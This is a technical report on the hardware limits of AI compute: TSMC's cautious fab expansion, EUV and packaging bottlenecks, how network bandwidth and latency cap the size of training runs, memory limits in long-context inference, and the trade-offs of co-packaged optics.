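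A packaging failure usually destroys the dies and HBM already in the package. The mature version of CoWoS has yields of 95–99%, so this loss is small, but the newer version that Blackwell chips use has lower yields. Improving packaging yields produces more chips from the same supply of wafers and memory, which helps when those are also scarce.

### Why TSMC expands cautiously

TSMC has to choose its capacity years before it knows how much customers will buy. A new fab takes three to five years, and TSMC puts the total at five to seven years when the time to develop a new process is included. Some projects go faster, such as the second new Tainan fab, which TSMC disclosed in October 2026 and plans to have in production in the first half of 2028. That schedule is probably shorter because TSMC already had the site and much of the supporting infrastructure.

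If demand falls while TSMC is building a fab, the company still has to pay for the idle capacity. If demand exceeds its forecasts, it loses much less, because most customers have no other supplier and will wait. It therefore makes sense for TSMC to build for somewhat less demand than it expects.

TSMC's customers would prefer it to build more capacity, but TSMC takes the risk of building a fab while most of the revenue from an extra wafer goes to other companies. In Chiam and colleagues' example, a quarter of the N3 wafers planned for phones, or 109,000 wafers, would bring TSMC about $2.2 billion at $20,000 each. The 700,000 Rubin GPUs made from them would bring Nvidia $28 billion if each sold for $40,000. That GPU price is an assumption, but the gap would be wide at any plausible price.

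TSMC also has reason to doubt its customers' demand forecasts. Any company that fears a shortage may ask for more than it needs, and several cloud companies may each be planning to win the same business. Wei told analysts in July, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth," though he believes each customer is honest about its plans.

As a result, TSMC has responded slowly to the boom that began in late 2022. Its yearly investment didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, and 박 reports that its total capacity has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. In January 2026 TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion that year, and in July it raised this to $60–64 billion, with 70–80% for advanced processes and 10–20% for packaging, testing and related work. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that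 the company kept to that budget in October even as it raised its sales forecast. TSMC still expects to invest significantly more in 2026–2028 than in the previous three years, and forecasts for 2027 alone range from about $75 billion to $90 billion.

Wei has become more confident. In June he said that TSMC was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). By October the company had nearly 20 fabs under construction. His confidence comes partly from checks on whether customers will have somewhere to put their chips. TSMC tracks the progress of AI data centers and has sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supply in the United States. In October it reported that the findings were good and that demand still exceeded supply after allowing for power and customers' finances.

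If TSMC expects a power shortage, it may therefore build fewer fabs, which would reduce chip supply. So far the inspections have instead encouraged it to build more. But if TSMC did cut back, the resulting chip shortage could last several years longer than the power shortage.

### Lithography machines and other upstream limits

TSMC's existing fabs have no room for more machines. Chip production needs clean rooms, which are large halls with filtered air and very little vibration, and these have to be ready before anyone can install equipment. In March, Chiam and colleagues expected the shortage of clean-room space to keep TSMC from fully meeting demand for the next two years. Memory makers are short of clean-room space too.

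Once the clean rooms are ready, chipmakers must equip them. The hardest equipment to get may be the machines that print the finest layers using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Logic and memory fabs both use EUV, so memory makers adding HBM lines compete with TSMC for the same machines. In July, TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans. In October it described equipment supply as tight, though it said it had worked with suppliers well in advance.

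Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues that ASML will be the main limit on AI compute by 2030. Chipmakers can build clean rooms in two or three years if they have the money. ASML has more trouble expanding quickly because its machines contain parts that very few companies can make, including mirrors from the German firm Zeiss that must be almost perfectly smooth.

The computing power of new AI chips equals the number of leading-edge wafers, times AI's share of them, times the computing power from each wafer. It has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate it would grow nearly 100-fold in five years. As a rough calculation, suppose that the computing power from each wafer rises 30% a year, or 3.7-fold over the five years, and that AI's share of wafers rises from 10% to 80%. To sustain the 100-fold growth, the number of leading-edge wafers would then have to grow only 3.3-fold,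 or 27% a year.

After the first five years, AI's share has little room left to rise, so the number of wafers would have to grow by 92% a year to keep computing power growing 2.5-fold a year. ASML sold about 50 EUV machines in 2025 and has delivered roughly 300 in all, so sales at that rate add about 17% to the total each year. This is less than the 27% needed in the first five years and far less than the 92% needed afterwards.

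But EUV capacity can grow faster than the number of machines. Newer models handle more wafers per hour, and chipmakers can design processes that need EUV for fewer layers. TSMC did this when it replaced the first version of N3 with N3E, which uses far fewer EUV layers and costs less. An analyst on TSMC's July call also mentioned that ASML had just announced more EUV capacity for 2028. Buyers who will pay for a memory maker's machines could presumably help pay for ASML's expansion too.

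High-NA EUV, ASML's most advanced type of machine, is unlikely to help much before the end of the decade. It prints finer patterns, but each exposure covers only half the usual area, which is a drawback for large AI dies. TSMC plans to adopt it in 2030, when it expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough.

Patel's argument seems right about the direction. AI has grown much faster than wafer output by taking capacity from other products, and by 2027 it will have taken most of N3's capacity. Whether ASML is the tightest limit by 2030 depends mainly on demand. If the computing power of new chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, EUV machines would very likely run short, but slower growth would give ASML time to catch up.

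Shortages of cheaper parts can also delay accelerators. The finished package sits on a substrate, a small circuit board with layers of insulating film around a core of glass cloth and resin. Large packages need glass that barely expands when hot, and a single Japanese company, Nittobo, makes most of it. Epoch AI estimates that all the parts of an accelerator other than its dies, HBM and CoWoS packaging together cost only about $250–800. Buyers would pay several times more for a missing part, but the supplier would still need time to build another production line. In July, Wei also reported shortages of chip testers and of power-management chips, which come from much older fabs.

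### Electricity for chip factories

Making AI chips takes far less electricity than running them. An EUV machine draws roughly a megawatt, and a fab also runs its pumps, cooling and air filters day and night. TSMC used about 25 terawatt-hours in 2024, or around 9% of Taiwan's electricity. Even if AI chips accounted for a fifth of this, making them would take about 5 terawatt-hours a year, compared with 160–210 to run the AI chips installed by the end of 2025. Memory factories would add to the total but probably wouldn't change the comparison much.

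The location of the fabs is a bigger worry than the amount of electricity they use. Most leading-edge fabs are in Taiwan, which imports nearly all its fuel and closed its last nuclear reactor in 2025. It generates close to half its electricity from gas, but can store less than two weeks' supply of it. Fabs need steady power because even a brief interruption can ruin wafers that have been in production for weeks. TSMC plans 13 more advanced fabs and packaging plants on the island, which will also need reliable power. According to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, TSMC's management said in January 2026 that Taiwan's electricity was its first concern, but that its own wafer supply was the main bottleneck for AI.

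The 2026 war in the Middle East put some of this supply at risk. Qatar provides roughly a third of Taiwan's gas and a similar share of the world's helium, which fabs use to cool wafers, and its tankers must pass through the Strait of Hormuz. The war doesn't seem to have reduced TSMC's production much. The company's dollar revenue rose 12% in the second quarter and 16% in the third, probably more than price increases alone can explain. But stockpiles and replacement cargoes can hide a shortage for a while, and a longer interruption would be much harder to cover.

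## How does network bandwidth decide how much work the chips do?

Chips that share a model often wait for each other, which lowers their utilization, *u*. How long they wait depends on the speed of their links and on how the developer divides the work.

### Four ways to divide a model

A language model is a stack of layers, each made up mostly of large grids of weights called matrices. The numbers that pass from one layer to the next are called activations. In each training step, the chips run a batch of tokens forward through the layers to get predictions, then work backward to compute the gradients, which indicate how each weight should change to reduce the errors.

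With data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups combine their gradients in an all-reduce once per step. Each chip receives about two numbers for every weight it holds, one while the chips add up the gradients and one while they distribute the results. That amount hardly changes with the number of groups. A chip in a larger cluster therefore has the same traffic but a smaller share of the batch to process in the meantime.

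Tensor parallelism splits each matrix across the chips, so each chip computes only part of a layer's result. The chips must combine these partial results at every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, before they can continue.

Pipeline parallelism splits a model into stages and gives each chip a few whole layers. Network traffic is light because activations cross the network only where one chip's layers end and the next chip's begin. However, chips in later stages sit idle until their first work arrives, and chips in earlier stages sit idle at the end. Developers shrink this idle time, called the "bubble", by cutting the batch into microbatches. With 8 stages and 32 microbatches, a chip in a simple pipeline is idle 18% of the time. Giving each chip four separate groups of layers cuts this to 5%, but activations then cross the network about four times as often. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph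 (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, also describe a schedule that removes the bubble by moving some of the gradient work into the idle periods, though it needs about twice the memory.

Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. A router sends each token to only a few experts. The experts are spread across chips, so activations have to travel to the right chips and back at nearly every layer.

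| Split | What the chips send | How often | Network it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients | Once per step | Cluster network is usually enough |
| Tensor | Partial results | Every layer, forward and backward | Rack-scale |
| Pipeline | Activations | At each boundary between stages, for each microbatch | Cluster network is enough |
| Expert | Activations, to the experts and back | Nearly every layer | Rack-scale where possible |

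Large training runs combine several of these ways of splitting the work, because each becomes less efficient the further a developer pushes it. If total network traffic were the only concern, a 16-fold larger cluster should use about four times as much tensor parallelism and twice as much each of data and pipeline parallelism, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas. Finer splits also make the matrices on each chip smaller, which demands more memory bandwidth per calculation. An H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic needs matrices of roughly 900 by 900 or larger, or its HBM can't supply data fast enough to keep it busy.

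### The point at which the network binds

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two going forward and four going backward. Suppose that a model has *W* weights, a batch has *b* tokens, and *n* chips each do *C* useful FLOP per second. Then:

computing time = 6*Wb* / (*nC*)

If *m* chips share each copy of the model, each chip holds *W*/*m* weights. A gradient takes up two bytes and the all-reduce moves about two numbers per weight, so with a bandwidth of *B* bytes per second:

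all-reduce time = 4*W* / (*mB*)

Computation and communication can overlap, because the backward pass finishes the last layers first and the chips can send those layers' gradients while they work on earlier layers. If the two overlap fully, a step takes as long as the slower one.

For a model with 1 trillion weights and a batch of 60 million tokens, each training step takes 3.6 seconds of computing on 100,000 chips that each do 10^15 useful FLOP per second. If each copy of the model is spread over 64 chips and each chip has 50 gigabytes per second of network bandwidth, the all-reduce takes 1.25 seconds, so it can finish while the chips are still computing. With 400,000 chips, computing takes 0.9 seconds but the all-reduce still takes 1.25, so the step lasts 1.25 seconds and utilization falls by 28%. Doubling the bandwidth cuts the all-reduce to 0.63 seconds and recovers the lost utilization,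 but doubling it again would not make the step any shorter, because computing still takes 0.9 seconds.

Setting the two times equal gives the largest cluster that the network can keep busy:

*n* = 1.5 *bmB* / *C*

In the example, the limit is 288,000 chips. It doesn't depend on the number of weights, because a larger model increases computing and traffic in the same proportion. Beyond the limit, extra chips add nothing unless the developer also changes the batch, the split or the network. The 400,000 chips therefore do the work of 288,000, and doubling their bandwidth would add as much computing as 112,000 more chips running at full efficiency. That would require more or faster optical links, which may also be scarce.

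Only the ratio of *B* to *C* matters, so faster chips need proportionally faster links to keep the limit the same. The example uses roughly the speed of a B200 at 44% utilization and the cluster link of an H100. The B300 has twice that link speed, which would raise the limit to 576,000 chips. But at 16-bit precision, Blackwell chips are also more than twice as fast as the H100, so the ratio has hardly changed between the two generations.

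Full overlap is optimistic. In a common arrangement, half the traffic is updated weights, which the chips must distribute during the next forward pass. That pass is only a third of the computing, so the network starts to slow the step at about 192,000 chips. With no overlap, even the 100,000-chip cluster would lose 26% of its utilization.

Mixture-of-experts models reach the network limit with fewer chips. If each token uses a tenth of the weights, computing takes a tenth as long, but the chips still have to combine gradients for every weight. The network would then become the bottleneck at 28,800 chips. A developer could raise that limit by spreading each copy of the model over 640 chips instead of 64, but more activations would then have to travel between racks.

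The chips that share a copy of the model also exchange data with each other. Suppose the example's model has 100 layers and the 64 chips form eight pipeline stages, each with eight-way tensor parallelism. In the 100,000-chip cluster, each copy handles 38,400 tokens per step. Tensor parallelism then sends each chip at least 119 gigabytes per step, nearly twice as much as the all-reduce. This takes about 0.13 seconds at the 900 gigabytes per second of Nvidia's rack-scale network and 2.4 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second. The transfer is hard to overlap with computation because the next layer needs the result. By contrast, only about 2.7 gigabytes cross each pipeline boundary in each direction.

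### How large can a training run get?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a training run could get before moving data became the main obstacle. Testing this directly would take millions of GPUs, so they wrote a simulator. Given the size of a training run, it calculates the shape of the model and the batch from published scaling rules, then searches the possible ways of splitting the work across GPUs for the smallest cluster that could finish in three months. They considered scaling efficient until utilization fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

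For H100s in eight-chip servers, this happens at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, or 7 × 10^28 for mixture-of-experts models. The older A100 does slightly better, with a limit of 3 × 10^28 for ordinary models. The largest efficient training run can shrink when arithmetic improves faster than the network, and an H100 server has about 3.2 times the arithmetic speed of an A100 server but only twice the network bandwidth. The estimates are good only to within a factor of ten or so, so the difference between the two chips is less certain than the reason for it.

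These runs are much bigger than the worked example. Finishing 2 × 10^28 FLOP in three months would take about 2.5 million chips at 10^15 useful FLOP per second each. The limit of 288,000 chips doesn't apply here because the model would have about 13 trillion weights, and the simulator can spread each copy of it over far more than 64 chips.

Utilization declines gradually beyond the threshold. If the developer keeps adjusting the split, doubling the number of chips still increases output by roughly 60–70%. Limited bandwidth therefore makes larger runs more expensive but doesn't rule them out.

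GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP is about 1/21 of the threshold. Training compute was growing 4.2-fold a year when Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote, and at that rate the largest run would reach the threshold in about two years. But 2.5 million chips as fast as a B200 equal almost 6 million H100s, or over a quarter of the world's stock if that is about 20 million. A single developer may therefore run short of chips before data movement becomes a serious problem.

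### Latency and batch size

More bandwidth doesn't remove latency, the delay between starting an operation and getting its result. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, and they assume 9 microseconds once network delays are included. A model with 100 layers of two matrices each needs 400 multiplications in sequence for the forward and backward passes, so at that latency a training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

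This delay is negligible in current training, but it limits how large a model can be. Suppose developers train a model on 20 tokens per weight, in batches of 4 million tokens. A model with about 440 trillion weights would then need 2.2 billion steps, which at 3.6 milliseconds each would take the full three months allowed for training. The run would use about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, and adding chips could not make a larger run finish in time.

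A larger batch eases both limits because it gives more chips enough work to stay busy and reduces the number of steps. In the simplified formulas, the largest possible run is proportional to (*b*/*L*)^2, where *b* is the batch size and *L* is the number of layers. Doubling the batch therefore quadruples the largest possible run, and wide, shallow models can scale further than deep ones.

Larger batches have diminishing returns. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of how the weights should change, and once that estimate is good enough, adding more tokens improves it very little. In a standard model of this effect, a step at a certain batch size makes half the progress it would with an infinite batch. Doubling that batch size raises the progress to two thirds. The step then uses twice as much computing but makes only a third more progress, so utilization can stay high while a third of the computing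 is wasted.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the useful batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, or about 1.5-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek found something closer to a cube root. Using that rule would raise the efficient limit for H100s from 2 × 10^28 FLOP to 3 × 10^33. They consider this rather optimistic, but no hardware change they modeled makes nearly as much difference. The forecast therefore depends more on how the useful batch size grows with compute, which is still unsettled, than on network speed.

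### What larger racks change

The 2024 estimate is for servers that join eight H100s with fast links, but Nvidia's newer racks join 72 chips. A larger group can hold more of the model, so it does more computing for every byte it receives from outside.

The simplified version of the 2024 model treats a whole server as one large chip. If that unit contains nine times as many H100s, with the same bandwidth for each, the formula raises the limit set by the links between units 81-fold, to about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP, but other limits would apply first. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated a network that joined any number of H100s at the speed of the links inside a server, and the threshold rose only to 4 × 10^29. The threshold for 72-chip racks probably lies between 2 × 10^28 and 4 × 10^29, perhaps toward the upper end. This should be roughly true of Blackwell chips too, because their arithmetic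 and links are both about twice as fast as the H100's.

| Change to the H100 system | Efficient limit for an ordinary model |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| A tenth of the latency | 1 × 10^29 |
| Fast links between all chips | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both | 5 × 10^31 |

Lower latency alone raises the limit 5-fold and faster links alone raise it 20-fold, but together they raise it 2,500-fold. If only one improves, the other soon becomes the constraint, much as the scarcer input does in the fixed-proportions model.

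Cost is likely to stop developers before data movement does. At the 2024 rental price of about $3.50 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars. Larger racks have probably raised the data movement limit above any run a developer could afford this decade. They also give developers more freedom to split the work of ordinary-sized runs in ways that keep utilization high.

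### Utilization in real training runs

Published measurements are rare because leading labs now keep most details of their training secret, but Meta has released some. Its 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reported 43% utilization for Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384, with the same batch size of about 16 million tokens. In April 2025, Meta reported 390 trillion FLOP per second for each of the 32,000 GPUs training Llama 4 Behemoth, a larger mixture-of-experts model. If those were H100s, this was about 20% of their peak speed at the 8-bit precision Meta used, or 39% of their 16-bit peak.

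Meta attributed the small drop for Llama 3 to the smaller batch that each copy of the model received, which leaves less work to fill the pipeline. Gradient traffic doesn't explain the drop, because Meta split the model over 128 chips, and the formula then gives an all-reduce of about a quarter of a second, compared with about six seconds of computing. The peak speed of the links was evidently not the problem at that scale. The chips still ran at less than half their peak speed, partly because of memory delays, pipeline bubbles and communication that the computing couldn't hide.

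### Memory and long contexts in inference

Inference also moves a lot of data, though it needs no gradients. The chips store intermediate results for every earlier token in a KV cache, which they read each time they generate another token. Elmeleegy (2026) explains in the Nvidia article *More Performance From Every Byte* that the weights and the KV cache compete for space in HBM. Operators can move some of the cache to ordinary memory or storage, which are cheaper but slower.

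AI agents, which work through long tasks in many turns, have made the cache much larger. *AgentX*, a SemiAnalysis article (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), reports that long agent sessions now dominate inference traffic. In NVIDIA's (2026) analysis of 230 coding and office tasks from a new benchmark, the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th, though few tasks lasted that long.

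Batching lets many users share one reading of the weights, but the chip must read each user's context separately for every token it generates. If a model stores 70 kilobytes per token of context, a 200,000-token context is 14 gigabytes, which a B200 takes 1.75 milliseconds to read. Even if it did nothing else, the chip could generate only about 570 tokens per second at that length, compared with 3,800 at 30,000 tokens, and faster arithmetic would not raise either limit.

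Storing the context saves arithmetic. In Quilici and colleagues' benchmark, the chips can reuse over 95% of the context from earlier turns. For a 200,000-token context, they would have to process fewer than 10,000 new tokens, if the system can store the rest and retrieve it quickly. When chips have to process a long prompt from the start, the time this takes depends on the model's design. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a September 2026 study which found that the wait for the first token grew with the square of the context length for GPT-5.6 and almost in proportion to it for Claude 5. Doubling the context would therefore roughly quadruple the wait for GPT-5.6 and double it for Claude 5.

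### Why larger racks help inference

Mixture-of-experts models need fast links even when they aren't being trained. Suppose a model has 60 expert layers and sends each token to eight experts in each layer, as 7,000 numbers that take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. Each token then causes about 10 megabytes of traffic, so a B300's cluster link of 100 gigabytes per second could carry the traffic for about 10,000 tokens per second. If the model uses 30 billion weights per token, processing tokens at that rate would use only 7% of a B200's peak speed at 4-bit precision. A network running at 900 gigabytes per second would let the chip reach up to about 60% of its peak. Developers can reduce the traffic by training the router to prefer experts on nearby chips, but most of it should still go over the rack-scale network.

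A larger rack also means that each chip reads fewer weights. The following example uses a model with a trillion 4-bit weights, or 500 gigabytes, and contexts of 200,000 tokens. It assumes that each chip reads all its weights once for every token it generates for a user, and counts only the time spent reading memory.

| | 8 linked B200s | 72 linked B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on each chip | 62.5 GB | 6.9 GB |
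| Time to read them | 7.8 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Users per chip at 50 tokens per second each | 7.0 | 10.9 |
| Users per chip at 100 tokens per second each | 1.3 | 5.2 |

The larger rack and the smaller system use the same chips and memory. At 50 tokens per second, each token must be generated within 20 milliseconds, and a chip in the larger rack can serve 1.6 times as many users as one in the smaller system. At 100 tokens per second, the limit is 10 milliseconds. The smaller system needs most of that time to read the model's weights, so the larger rack's advantage grows to about fourfold.

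Network latency limits how fast a model can generate tokens. A model with 60 expert layers needs about 120 exchanges between chips for each token. If each exchange takes 10 microseconds, a typical delay for an all-reduce within a server, they take 1.2 milliseconds in total. That is 6% of the time available for each token at 50 tokens per second, but 19% at 161 tokens per second, the speed of the fastest Vera Rubin result.

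The largest recent improvement appears in provisional benchmark results from NVIDIA, in which Vera Rubin produced 11 times as many tokens per kilowatt as the GB300 when each user got at least 50 tokens per second. Rubin produced 28 times as many tokens per chip, but each chip's share of the system drew two and a half times as much power. Both chips come in 72-chip racks, so the results don't measure the benefit of connecting more chips.

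No single part of the hardware improved anywhere near 28-fold. Elmeleegy puts the increase in HBM capacity per chip at about 3%. Some of the gain probably comes from better software, and some from the speed requirement itself. The GB300 system served only one request per chip, compared with 32 for Rubin, so it benefited very little from batching. As in the table, a moderate improvement in memory or networking can let a system close to its speed limit serve disproportionately more users.

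### Why inference capacity outgrew computing power

These effects help explain why the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, as Li found in November 2026, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Memory bandwidth probably accounts for most of the difference. Epoch AI separately estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year. If inference depended only on bandwidth, capacity would have grown by about that much. Larger racks, faster links and greater memory capacity could easily account for the remaining 12%. This split is approximate because the growth rates may not cover the same period, and because better links also let chips make fuller use of their memory bandwidth.

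## Can the supply of switches and optical links keep up with chips?

Network bandwidth has to grow about as fast as computing power to keep AI chips busy. Networking parts come largely from different factories than the chips do, and by late 2026 one of the main laser makers was sold out for more than two years ahead.

### What a network is made of

A switch receives data on one port and forwards it through another. The largest switch chips handle 102.4 terabits per second, enough for 128 ports of 800 gigabits each. Short links carry data as electrical signals over copper cables, and longer ones carry it as light through glass fiber.

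An optical transceiver plugs into the front of a switch or server and converts between electrical and optical signals. A laser supplies the light, a modulator varies it to encode the data, and a photodetector turns incoming light back into an electrical signal. Most transceivers also contain a digital signal processor (DSP), which cleans up the electrical signal after it crosses 15–30 centimeters of circuit board. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, a SemiAnalysis guide (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026), estimates that the DSP accounts for about half of a transceiver's power and 20–30% of the cost of its parts.

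In a cluster of Nvidia GB300 racks with three layers of switches, the network accounts for an estimated 15% of the total cost. Only the servers cost more. Transceivers make up 60% of the network's cost, or about 9% of the cluster's.

### Why links multiply faster than chips

One switch can join only as many chips as it has ports, so larger clusters stack switches in layers. Below the top layer, each switch uses half its ports for links down toward the chips and half for links up to the next layer. If each switch has *k* ports, a network with *L* layers can connect at most:

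2(*k*/2)<sup>*L*</sup> chips

With 128 ports per switch, two layers can connect 8,192 chips and three can connect 524,288.

When every layer of the network carries the full bandwidth, each layer needs one link per chip. Patel and colleagues' parts list for a two-layer cluster of 18,432 GPUs fits this rule. It has 18,432 single-port transceivers and 27,648 dual-port ones, which gives each GPU four ports, enough for both ends of two links. A two-layer cluster of 8,000 chips therefore needs 16,000 links, while a three-layer cluster of 100,000 chips needs 300,000. The number of chips rises 12.5-fold and the number of links almost 19-fold. If each chip's bandwidth also doubles, total link capacity has to grow more than 37-fold.

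Developers can get by with fewer links. Meta gave the top layer of its Llama 3 cluster's network a seventh of the full bandwidth and arranged the training job so that little traffic crossed it. That cuts the requirement from three links per chip to just over two. Switches with more ports can also remove a layer. Nvidia's largest switch puts four switch chips in one box to provide 512 ports, enough to connect 131,072 AI chips in two layers.

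### Why copper keeps the fastest networks small

Nvidia's rack-scale network runs entirely on copper, which is cheap and uses little power over short distances. But copper loses more of a signal as the frequency rises, and the loss compounds with distance. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026) reports that at 200 gigabits per second per lane, the current top speed, a signal loses 22 decibels between a processor and the front panel, so less than 1% of its power arrives. At this speed, an unpowered copper cable reaches just under a meter. Adding electronics to the cable extends its reach to about three meters but uses more energy. Patel and colleagues put the practical limit at two meters.

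Kohli and Teissier count more than 5,000 copper cables in an NVL72 rack, totaling 3.2 kilometers, so the average cable is about 60 centimeters long. To connect more chips with copper, Nvidia has to pack them more tightly. Its planned Kyber rack holds 576 GPU dies, compared with 144 in the GB300 version of the NVL72. Patel and colleagues' figures imply that a GB300 rack draws roughly 140 kilowatts, while Nvidia put Kyber at about 600 kilowatts when it unveiled the design in 2025. A data center has to deliver that power and remove the heat in the space of one rack.

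Increasing the bandwidth of each wire is also becoming harder. For Rubin, Nvidia doubled the bandwidth by sending data in both directions over the same wires at once. It can't use this method to double bandwidth again, and Patel and colleagues think the next doubling of signal speed will be difficult and are uncertain when it will come.

Optical links let a company spread a fast network over many racks instead. Huawei already joins 384 chips this way, and Kohli and Teissier report that Huawei and Google each plan groups of more than 9,000. But these networks need many more transceivers. A Blackwell GPU has 7.2 terabits per second of rack-scale bandwidth in each direction. Carrying that optically would take nine 800-gigabit transceivers at the GPU and nine at the switches, or 18 per GPU, while a three-layer cluster network needs the equivalent of only six.

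### How much power the network uses

Engineers measure a link's efficiency in picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit. At one picojoule per bit, a link carrying a terabit per second draws one watt. Kohli and Teissier estimate the total for each type of link, including the circuits that drive it:

| Type of link | Design | Energy per bit |
|---|---|---|
| Passive copper | Unpowered cable, up to about 1 meter | 5 pJ |
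| Pluggable optics | Transceiver with a DSP | 13.5 pJ |
| Linear pluggable optics | Transceiver without a DSP | 10 pJ |
| Co-packaged optics | Optical parts beside the chip | About 8 pJ |

The figure for ordinary pluggable optics may be too low. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) gives up to 21 picojoules per bit for the transceiver alone. Patel and colleagues' figure of 16–17 watts for an 800-gigabit transceiver is almost the same when converted to energy per bit. Adding the 3.5 picojoules needed to send each bit to the transceiver brings the total to about 24, three times the figure for co-packaged optics.

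Patel and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 GB300 GPUs with three layers of switches needs 435 megawatts for its computing equipment, including 17 megawatts for transceivers. Transceivers use 45% of the network's power, so the whole network uses about 38 megawatts, or 9% of the computing equipment's power. This is consistent with Epoch AI's breakdown, in which all equipment outside the servers, including management machines, uses about 12% of that power. If the site's PUE is 1.4, the network uses a little over 6% of the facility's total power.

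The 9% doesn't include the copper links inside the racks. Data on these links travels from a GPU to a switch and then to another GPU. At 5 picojoules per bit for each leg, the links use about 72 watts per GPU, or another 3% of the computing equipment's power. Replacing the copper with pluggable optics would add 120 to 270 watts per GPU, depending on the energy estimate, while co-packaged optics would add only about 43 watts. Rubin's doubled bandwidth would double all these figures, which helps explain why Nvidia has stayed with copper for so long.

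TechInsights' *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO)* projects that transceivers in AI data centers will draw more than 2.5 gigawatts by 2030 if operators keep using pluggable designs.

### How co-packaged optics works

Co-packaged optics (CPO) moves the conversion to light from the front panel to the package that holds the switch chip or accelerator. In a CPO switch:

1. The switch chip sends an electrical signal a few centimeters or less to an optical engine. The signal is still clean enough that it doesn't need a DSP.
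2. A laser in a separate, replaceable module supplies a steady beam to the engine through a fiber.
3. Modulators in the engine encode the data by varying the light. Nvidia uses tiny silicon rings, each carrying 200 gigabits per second.
4. The light leaves through another fiber, which runs from the engine to a connector on the front of the switch.
5. At the other end, a photodetector and amplifier turn it back into an electrical signal.

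Manufacturers keep the laser outside the package because it is the part most likely to fail and works poorly when hot. But this loses some light at each connection, so the laser has to be more powerful.

Nvidia claims its Spectrum-X switches with co-packaged optics (CPO) make a network five times as power-efficient as one with pluggable optics, with 75% fewer lasers and ten times as long between failures (张, *英伟达CPO交换机全面量产，AI数据中心迈入“硅光时代”！*). Other estimates of the power saving are lower. Patel and colleagues estimate the optical parts of an earlier Nvidia CPO switch use 73% less power than transceivers. Meta measured a 65% saving on a Broadcom switch, from about 15 watts to 5.4 watts per 800 gigabits of bandwidth.

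The savings look much smaller for a whole cluster, because the switch chips still need power and the servers use far more of it than the network does. The table gives Patel and colleagues' estimates for replacing a three-layer network that uses ordinary transceivers. The last column assumes that CPO switches, which have more ports, also remove a network layer.

| Saving from CPO | Three layers | Two layers |
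|---|---|---|
| Network power | 23% | 48% |
| Cluster power | 2% | 4% |
| Network cost | 31% | 46% |
| Cluster cost | 3% | Up to 7% |

TechNews' *每機櫃可省 3kW 功耗！Lambda 開箱輝達首款 CPO 交換器* (2026) reports that Lambda, a cloud company that received some of Nvidia's first CPO switches, expects to save 3 kilowatts per rack. If this refers to a rack of 72 GPUs, the saving is also about 2%. Even a small saving can be valuable at a site that has run out of power. A 4% saving in the 435-megawatt cluster would free enough electricity for about 8,000 more GPUs.

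Some CPO designs save little energy, however. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* finds that CPO uses about as much energy as linear pluggable optics when the wiring to the optical engines has to spread well beyond the edge of the chip.

### Reliability and repair

A technician can replace a faulty transceiver in moments without switching anything off, but replacing a broken fiber connection in a CPO switch requires opening the box and working around the other fibers. In *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics*, Yi and Wilkerson (2026) point out that one bad optical part can force an operator to replace the whole package. They argue that reliability may matter more than energy per bit for large AI systems.

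As with stacks of HBM, putting many parts in one package lowers yields. Nvidia's Spectrum-X package has 36 optical engines soldered to it. If each had a 99% chance of working, all 36 would work in only 70% of packages. Nvidia needs just 32 engines and keeps the other four as spares, which makes the problem much less serious.

The best reliability data comes from Meta, which ran 15 of Broadcom's CPO switches in a laboratory for about 11 months. Patel and colleagues report an average of 2.6 million hours between failures for each 400-gigabit port, compared with 0.5–1 million for pluggable transceivers. The 300,000 links in a three-layer cluster of 100,000 GPUs have the equivalent of 1.2 million such ports. At these rates, the cluster would have roughly 30–60 failures a day with pluggable optics and 11 with CPO. But the CPO figure is based on only about six failures in 15 million port-hours.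 Faults that technicians couldn't repair were rare, at 0.06%, but each could disable 64 ports of 800 gigabits.

Better evidence should come from customers' data centers. *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Lambda has connected more than 10,000 GPUs in Quebec with CPO switches. The companies describe this as the first large-scale deployment for production AI work. If the network has two layers, its switches have the equivalent of about 60,000 ports of 400 gigabits and would accumulate as many port-hours in 11 days as Meta's test did in 11 months.

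Customers also worry about losing bargaining power. They can choose among many transceiver makers, but they have to buy a CPO switch's optics from the switch vendor. Patel and colleagues estimate that the optical engines for one Nvidia switch cost about $36,000 to make, half the price of the equivalent transceivers. But if Nvidia took a 60% profit margin, the customer would pay $80,000–90,000, more than the transceivers cost.

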